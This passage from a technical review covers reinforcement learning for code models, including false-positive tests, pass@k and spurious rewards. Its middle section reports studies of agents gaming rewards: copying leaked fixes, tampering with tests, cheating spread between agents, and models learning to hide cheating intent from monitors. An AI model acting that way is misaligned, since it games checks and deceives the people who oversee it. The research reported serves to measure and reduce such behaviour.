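Catching false positives also brought little benefit in the SWE-Gym experiment. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 of the 512 audited tasks. The training reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points, almost entirely because the new tests rejected patches the old ones would have accepted. In two runs, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model that had never trained with them. Its held-out scores, in the last row of the table above, were not clearly different.

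### Why one study found a large gain from stronger tests

Liu and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Arctic-SWE*. They started with 17,861 repair tasks that had passed the standard check. An agent wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task and scored them with the real training tests. On 5,351 tasks, or 30 percent, a wrong patch earned the full reward. The researchers strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of them, once with the old tests and once with the new ones.

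With the stronger tests, the model reached 59.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates. With the old tests, it never exceeded 55.5 percent in 350 updates, though it appeared to learn its training tasks faster. By update 250, it had passed the old tests on all eight attempts in a group for 40.9 percent of those tasks, compared with 29.0 percent under the stronger tests. Some of the patches that passed the old tests must have been wrong.

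Task selection probably explains much of the disagreement. Every task in this comparison had tests that a known wrong patch could pass. The MBPP experiment used ordinary tasks, many of which had adequate tests. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the extra tests covered about a quarter of the tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. If only a small part of the reward changes, the effect should be small.

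The effect of rewarding a wrong program may also depend on how it is wrong. A short MBPP function that fails on an unusual input can still use mostly the right method, so rewarding it also reinforces that method. A repair agent has up to 100 turns to find a patch that passes a loose test without fixing the bug, and rewarding that patch may teach it to stop too early. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage could be positive in the first case and negative in the second, but nobody has measured it for either.

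The evidence also differs in strength. Liu and colleagues made only one run with each set of tests, so the stronger tests' lead at every matched checkpoint comes from a single pair of runs. The MBPP experiment had five runs per version, but used tiny models and short programs. Together, the results suggest that tests can do substantial harm when they are loose on most of the training tasks, and that an occasional false positive on simple problems does little harm.

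### When the model games the tests

Reward hacking is a special kind of false positive. The counting program is an ordinary one that attempts the task but passes because of a gap in the tests. A model that hacks the reward also receives a reward of 1, but it passes by exploiting the tests or the environment, for example by finding the published fix, altering the tests or recognising the test inputs.

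The two problems need different remedies. More tests can catch the counting program. But if an agent copies the published fix, its final code is correct, so testing that code can't reveal that it was copied. A method of finding answers also works on many tasks, so training can reinforce it repeatedly, as it did the trigger words.

Training can also reward a bad process when the model isn't gaming the tests. Liu and colleagues found that the software around their agent silently corrected badly formatted commands. When an attempt containing such commands passed, the update reinforced the bad formatting along with the fix. One run reached 74.5 percent success on its training tasks, then began to collapse as formatting errors increased. A run that also checked the raw text of each command didn't collapse.

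Estimates of how often models hack their rewards vary widely with the setting. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks that no legitimate program can pass, so any pass is proof of cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally did so more often. These results describe behavior when cheating is the only way to pass, which is unusual.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed what its agents did on ordinary repair tasks. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the repositories and cut off network access where tasks didn't need it. Even so, agents retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3 percent of training attempts. Those attempts passed 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent overall, so they were rewarded more often. Attempts in which agents tampered with the tests or the software that ran them passed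 less often than average, which suggests that protecting the environment had removed the advantage of tampering.

Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the faulty test instead. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

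These figures come mainly from one OpenAI model, and models differed widely. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for one model and from 17 to 58 percent for another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating carried over to new problems only sometimes. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents who had seen none. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2 percent of the others. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

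Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so the experiments don't measure the effect of training. The theory at the start of this section suggests that training would make the problem worse. If a faulty test rejects every correct program and passes only cheats, TPR is zero and FPR is above zero, so J is negative. Training on that test rewards cheating once the model finds a cheat that works.

### What reduced reward hacking

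Isolating the environment is the most direct remedy. Liu and colleagues found that an agent used leaked solutions in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro. They found no such cases after they removed the later history from each repository and blocked outgoing network traffic. The share of tasks the agent solved fell from 65 to 50 percent, which shows how much leaks can inflate a score.

Isolation can't block every route, so the Qwen Team also monitored behaviour during training. Its monitor examined the commands, file accesses and network requests in each attempt, and attempts that matched a suspicious pattern received a penalty. Between stages of training, another language model reviewed recent attempts and added new patterns. The table compares training with and without the monitor:

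| Benchmark | Passed without suspicious behaviour: no monitor | With monitor | Passed with suspicious behaviour: no monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The total pass rate, counting both clean passes and shortcuts, averaged 68.8 percent without the monitor and 61.1 percent with it, so the model without the monitor looked better by test results alone. Its clean score understates its ability, since it might have solved some tasks properly if it hadn't taken a shortcut.

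The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the score, so a model that learned to avoid detection would score as well as one that had stopped cheating. Vaid cites earlier studies in which models learned to do this. In one, a monitor read the model's written reasoning, and under strong training pressure the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. In another, penalizing only final actions also led to concealment. The Qwen monitor checks actions throughout the attempt, which are harder to disguise than a statement of intent, but only an independent check could show how much it misses.

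Rejecting a cheat afterwards was less effective in Vaid's experiments. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, which was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from other agents worked better when nobody had yet accepted the cheat. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they had no warning, 12 did after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 did after two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, most agents cheated even after a warning.

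Including a note that the test was faulty also reduced cheating, from 86 to 44 percent in one model but only from 95 to 81 percent in another. Ordinary binary reward gives a model no reason to report a faulty test itself, because the report earns 0, the same as broken code, unless the developer counts a correct report as a success.

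## Can this training teach programs the base model could not find?

A policy gradient reinforces only programs that the model has sampled, even when every verdict is correct. Many researchers therefore suspect that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, so that it often writes correct programs it used to write occasionally. Others argue that it can help the model discover correct programs that the base model would practically never have written.

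Researchers usually test this with pass@k at large k. If training raises the score for one attempt but not for several hundred, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve without learning to solve new ones.

### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for a range of open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. One was a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 12,000 programming problems. On three sets of coding problems, the trained model did better than its base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. A 14-billion-parameter coding model showed a similar pattern on LiveCodeBench.

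Yue and colleagues list which problems each version of the smaller model solved in a stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 in common, so the trained model solved one problem that the base model missed and missed four that the base model solved.

They also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested the model on 821 others:

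| GRPO updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while lowering its chance of success over many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.001. The average probability of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but the average probability of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 0.997 to 0.61.

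Reduced variety explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. A model trained instead on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

The researchers also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, as expected if training had only made the model favor answers it could already produce. But they checked only two mathematics problems. They attribute the limit to current methods and suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might overcome it.

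### What the theory rules out

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave a theoretical argument for the sceptical view in *The Invisible Leash*. In an early version of the paper, they proved that training on the model's own samples can never find a correct program if the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero. However, a language model gives every token some probability, as they acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't exclude any actual program.

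Another theorem limits how much training can raise the probability of a program that the base model almost never produces, if the trained model stays close to the base model in KL divergence. The limit includes the term √(2δ), where δ is the divergence allowed. Even δ = 0.02 makes this term 0.2, so the theorem would still let a program's probability rise from almost zero to 20 percent. Many training runs also have no KL penalty to keep δ small.

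A revised version drops the zero-probability theorem and calculates what an ideal update would do. This update multiplies the probability of every correct program by the same factor w and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The success probability changes from p to

new p = w × p / (1 − p + w × p).

If p is 0.001 and w is 1,000, the new success probability is about 0.5. Strictly speaking, this is sharpening, since the model already had some chance of writing each program, but it would look like a new ability to a user who makes only a few attempts.

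Under the ideal update, pass@k can't fall for any k, so the theory doesn't predict the losses that Yue and colleagues measured. Those losses probably arise because real training samples only a few attempts per problem and misses rare correct programs. The model also uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one can lower the chance of solving another.

### Problems gained and problems lost

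The ProRL paper, which describes an unusually long reinforcement learning run, disagrees with the sceptics. In Wu and colleagues' summary, it argues that earlier studies concentrated on areas such as mathematics, where base models may already be overtrained. Overtraining can end reinforcement learning too early unless developers carefully control the variety of the model's outputs. On logic puzzles that the base model found difficult, ProRL reports clear gains even when models were allowed many attempts at each puzzle.

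Wu and colleagues retested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model and several others, problem by problem. The table shows the results on two versions of LiveCodeBench, with 2,048 attempts per problem before and after training:

| Trained model | Version | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 5 | 129 | 10 | 21 | 163 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 6 | 54 | 1 | 3 | 73 |
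| AceReason, 7 billion | 5 | 197 | 5 | 6 | 115 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 6 | 82 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 5 | 196 | 5 | 7 | 115 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 6 | 80 | 2 | 4 | 45 |

Losses exceeded gains in every row, but for the larger models the difference was only one or two problems. ProRL's model gained 10 problems and lost 21, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 14. The evidence is stronger across all the mathematics, science, language and coding benchmarks combined, where ProRL's model gained 36 problems and lost 163. With thousands of attempts, though, a few wrong answers that the checker accepts can also change these counts.

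On the logic puzzles, the results support both sides. One task was to colour a network of 20 points so that connected points had different colours. The base model almost never succeeded on the first attempt but solved 90 percent of the puzzles given 4,096 attempts. ProRL's model solved 88 percent on the first attempt. In a task called boxnet, ProRL's model was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, having solved 49 percent of the puzzles to the base model's 35 percent. But the base model solved every question about family relationships within 1,024 attempts, while ProRL's model solved only 88 percent.

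For these tests, Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more answer formats. ProRL's model had practised on such puzzles, while the base model often lost marks for the format of its answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining gains could come from formatting, or from combining steps that the base model could already do separately.

### A language the model had never seen

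ProRL trained on a large mixture of tasks, so it is hard to tell what produced a particular gain. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a more controlled test. DELTA's main puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. A factory can remove the first symbol on the tape and branch on its colour, or add a symbol to the end. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language with its own syntax and wrote new puzzles for it.

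HAS is a family of puzzles in which the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as a blue symbol followed by three reds. It had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had a pass@128 of zero. If this means 128 attempts at each test puzzle, the model's average success probability could still have been as high as about 0.0002, but a group of 16 attempts would almost never have contained a pass.

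The researchers tried several ways of training the model on these puzzles:

| Training | Result on HAS |
|---|---|
| Binary reward from the start | No progress |
| Pass-rate reward throughout | Levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Pass-rate reward, then binary reward | Under 1% for about 450 updates, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |
| The same, with replay of earlier successes | Earlier rise, but slower progress afterwards |
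| The same, with replay and feedback on failed tests | Earlier rise, but less stable training |
| Easier puzzles, then a related family, then HAS | Nearly all solved |
| Easier puzzles, then an unrelated family, then HAS | Stuck at a low level |

After training first with pass-rate reward as a warm-up and then with binary reward, the model solved all the test puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter model from another developer made a similar jump, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

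The model was probably learning something during the 450 flat updates. Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. A success rate of 0.1 percent would look like zero on a graph but still give about three passes every four updates, or nearly 350 over the whole period. If every tenfold improvement takes about the same time, going from 0.01 to 1 percent takes as long as going from 1 to 100 percent, but only the later improvement is visible on the graph.

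Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, the term for when a network memorises its training data and only much later generalises to new data. The resemblance is loose, because this model also failed the training puzzles until the jump.

One published attempt suggests what the model learned. The untrained model already proposed a sensible method, a machine that tracks how much of the pattern it has matched. But its program rejected the tape at the first wrong symbol, so it could accept only tapes that began with the pattern. It also left out the language's required keywords. After training, the model wrote valid code that returned to an earlier state after a mismatch and kept searching.

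The method is standard in computer science, and its name appeared in the base model's output. Training enabled the model to carry it out correctly in an unfamiliar language. In practice, this was a new ability, although it built on knowledge from pretraining.

### What made the puzzles learnable

The two sequences of easier puzzles show that difficulty alone doesn't determine which easier puzzles help. Both sequences began with the same basic families. One continued with puzzles about matching repeated colour patterns, and the other with puzzles that treat colours as binary digits and compare numbers. These two families were about equally hard, but only pattern matching prepared the model for HAS. Prakash and Buvanesh found something similar in their graph-search task, where only some kinds of easy graph led the model to a method that worked on hard ones.

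Sun and colleagues implemented replay by adding up to three recent correct answers when the same puzzle came up again. They suspect that progress after the jump was slower because an older version of the model had written those answers. They provided feedback by appending the failed tests to an attempt and letting the model continue, but the model often kept its original program.

The warm-up did not work on PREPEND, a harder family in which the program must put given symbols at the front of the tape. The language can add symbols only at the end, so one solution is to add a marker and the new symbols there, then move the original symbols behind them one by one until the marker reaches the front. With pass-rate reward, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

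### Why the warm-up made no difference on contest problems

Li and colleagues tried the same two-stage reward on ordinary contest problems, and it did no better than binary reward alone. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, but neither study varied them one at a time.

The similarity of the problems probably matters most. All the HAS puzzles need the same method, so a success on any one of them helps with the rest. During the flat period, the model made about 346,000 attempts to use that method. Li and colleagues made more than twice as many attempts in total but spread them over thousands of varied problems, with only about 223 attempts at each. If a contest problem needs an algorithm that few others use, a rare success on it may never recur. Sun and colleagues make a related point about large mixed training sets, where the model seldom returns to any particular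 hard problem.

The starting success probability also matters. In the contest experiment, binary reward alone produced a model that solved about three quarters of the training problems at least once, so the warm-up had little to add on those. On HAS, binary reward had almost nothing to reinforce, so even a small increase in that probability could determine whether training started. The warm-up also made training faster and steadier on another Manufactoria family where the base model occasionally succeeded.

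Partial credit may also have been a better guide in the new language than in contest programming. A program with invalid syntax fails every test, so pass-rate reward can teach the model to write valid programs before it can solve a puzzle, whereas contest models already write valid Python. A program that finds the pattern only at the start of the tape can also be a useful step towards one that finds it anywhere, but a slow contest program may need a completely different algorithm.

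### How far the new skill carried over

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write Python programs that predict where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. The 6,000 training problems covered six kinds of scene, such as rotating containers, moving containers and several balls at once. The base model solved some of these problems, so the researchers used binary reward throughout. The success rate stayed low until about update 200, then jumped to around 70 percent.

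| Test problems | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds of scene, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| New combinations of familiar features | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | Near 0% |

The base model had solved almost none of the combined scenes, so this result is good evidence that the trained model could put separately learned parts together. Sun and colleagues think code makes this easier because a program can merge two simulation modules without a new line of reasoning. The last row points to a limit, because an exact general simulator should also handle repeating motion. The model's programs may have relied on features of ordinary scenes.

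### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues selected ten mathematics problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it didn't solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran GRPO on a larger set.

Across five models, this method raised the average score with 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The number of unsolved test problems fell from 538 to 350, as the models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed 38 that they had solved before.

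Some of the new methods may have come from the teacher's solutions rather than from reinforcement learning. The study compares the full procedure only with the base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's solutions.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters solved 15.2 percent of MATH500, a standard set of math problems, on the first attempt, while Wu and colleagues measured 85.0 percent for a related model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer or write it in the expected format.

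### Rewarding a group for any success

Another approach is to train for pass@k directly, by rewarding a group of k attempts if at least one passes. The objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

k × (1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p.

The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that all the other attempts fail. A success changes the reward only in that case, because one success is enough for the group to be rewarded.

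With k = 8, the weight on ∇p is about 7.9 at p = 0.001, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and less than 0.000001 at p = 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves and gives almost no weight to those it usually solves. This should help preserve variety, because training does little to narrow the model further toward one way of solving an easy problem.

However, the objective depends only on p, so it doesn't reward variety itself. Its maximum is still at p = 1, even if the model always writes the same program. It also gives no signal when every attempt fails. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, a method of this kind, produced no correct paths on Prakash and Buvanesh's hard graphs. Such objectives may prevent losses like those in the GRPO run above, but they can't replace a warm-up or easier problems when p is practically zero.

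### Gains that don't need correct verdicts

The self-distillation experiment by Zhang and colleagues at Apple shows how much a model's score can rise without any tests in training. They sampled one program for each of about 10,000 contest problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
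|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |

These scores are for LiveCodeBench version 6. To generate the training programs, Zhang and colleagues sampled from the model at a higher temperature but allowed only the most likely tokens at each position. Fine-tuning on these programs makes very unlikely tokens even less likely, but the model keeps several options where more than one is good.

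At the start of `longest_run`, the model could reasonably begin with a loop or with `groupby`. Later, inside `max(best, …)`, only `run` makes sense. A low temperature reduces mistakes at the later position but also reduces variety at the start, while a high temperature increases both. Fine-tuning can affect the two positions differently. Adjusting the temperature of the original 30-billion-parameter Instruct model never raised its first-attempt score above 43.5 percent.

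The scores with five attempts also rose. On hard problems, the 30-billion-parameter Instruct model went from 31.1 to 54.1 percent. Pass@k can therefore rise, at least for small k, through better sampling, even when training gave no information about which programs are correct.

Random rewards are a more direct control because they should make the average policy-gradient update zero. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in reward signals, describes a study by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

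Shao and colleagues proposed that the improvement came from clipping, a rule that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the rule never stops that token from rising. As a result, even random rewards can favour what the model already tends to do. This model already tended to reason in code, which helps with mathematics.

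*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. But *Checking the Checkers* describes another study that argues the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found gains from spurious rewards on two tasks for a Llama model that almost never reasons in code, so reasoning in code can't explain every such gain.

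Another possible cause is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised answers, which training makes easier to retrieve. On problems the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

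The closest comparison for programming is the experiment by Rad and colleagues. Their model barely improved when the verdicts used to train it were right only half the time, so nearly all of the gain they saw with correct verdicts depended on those verdicts being correct.
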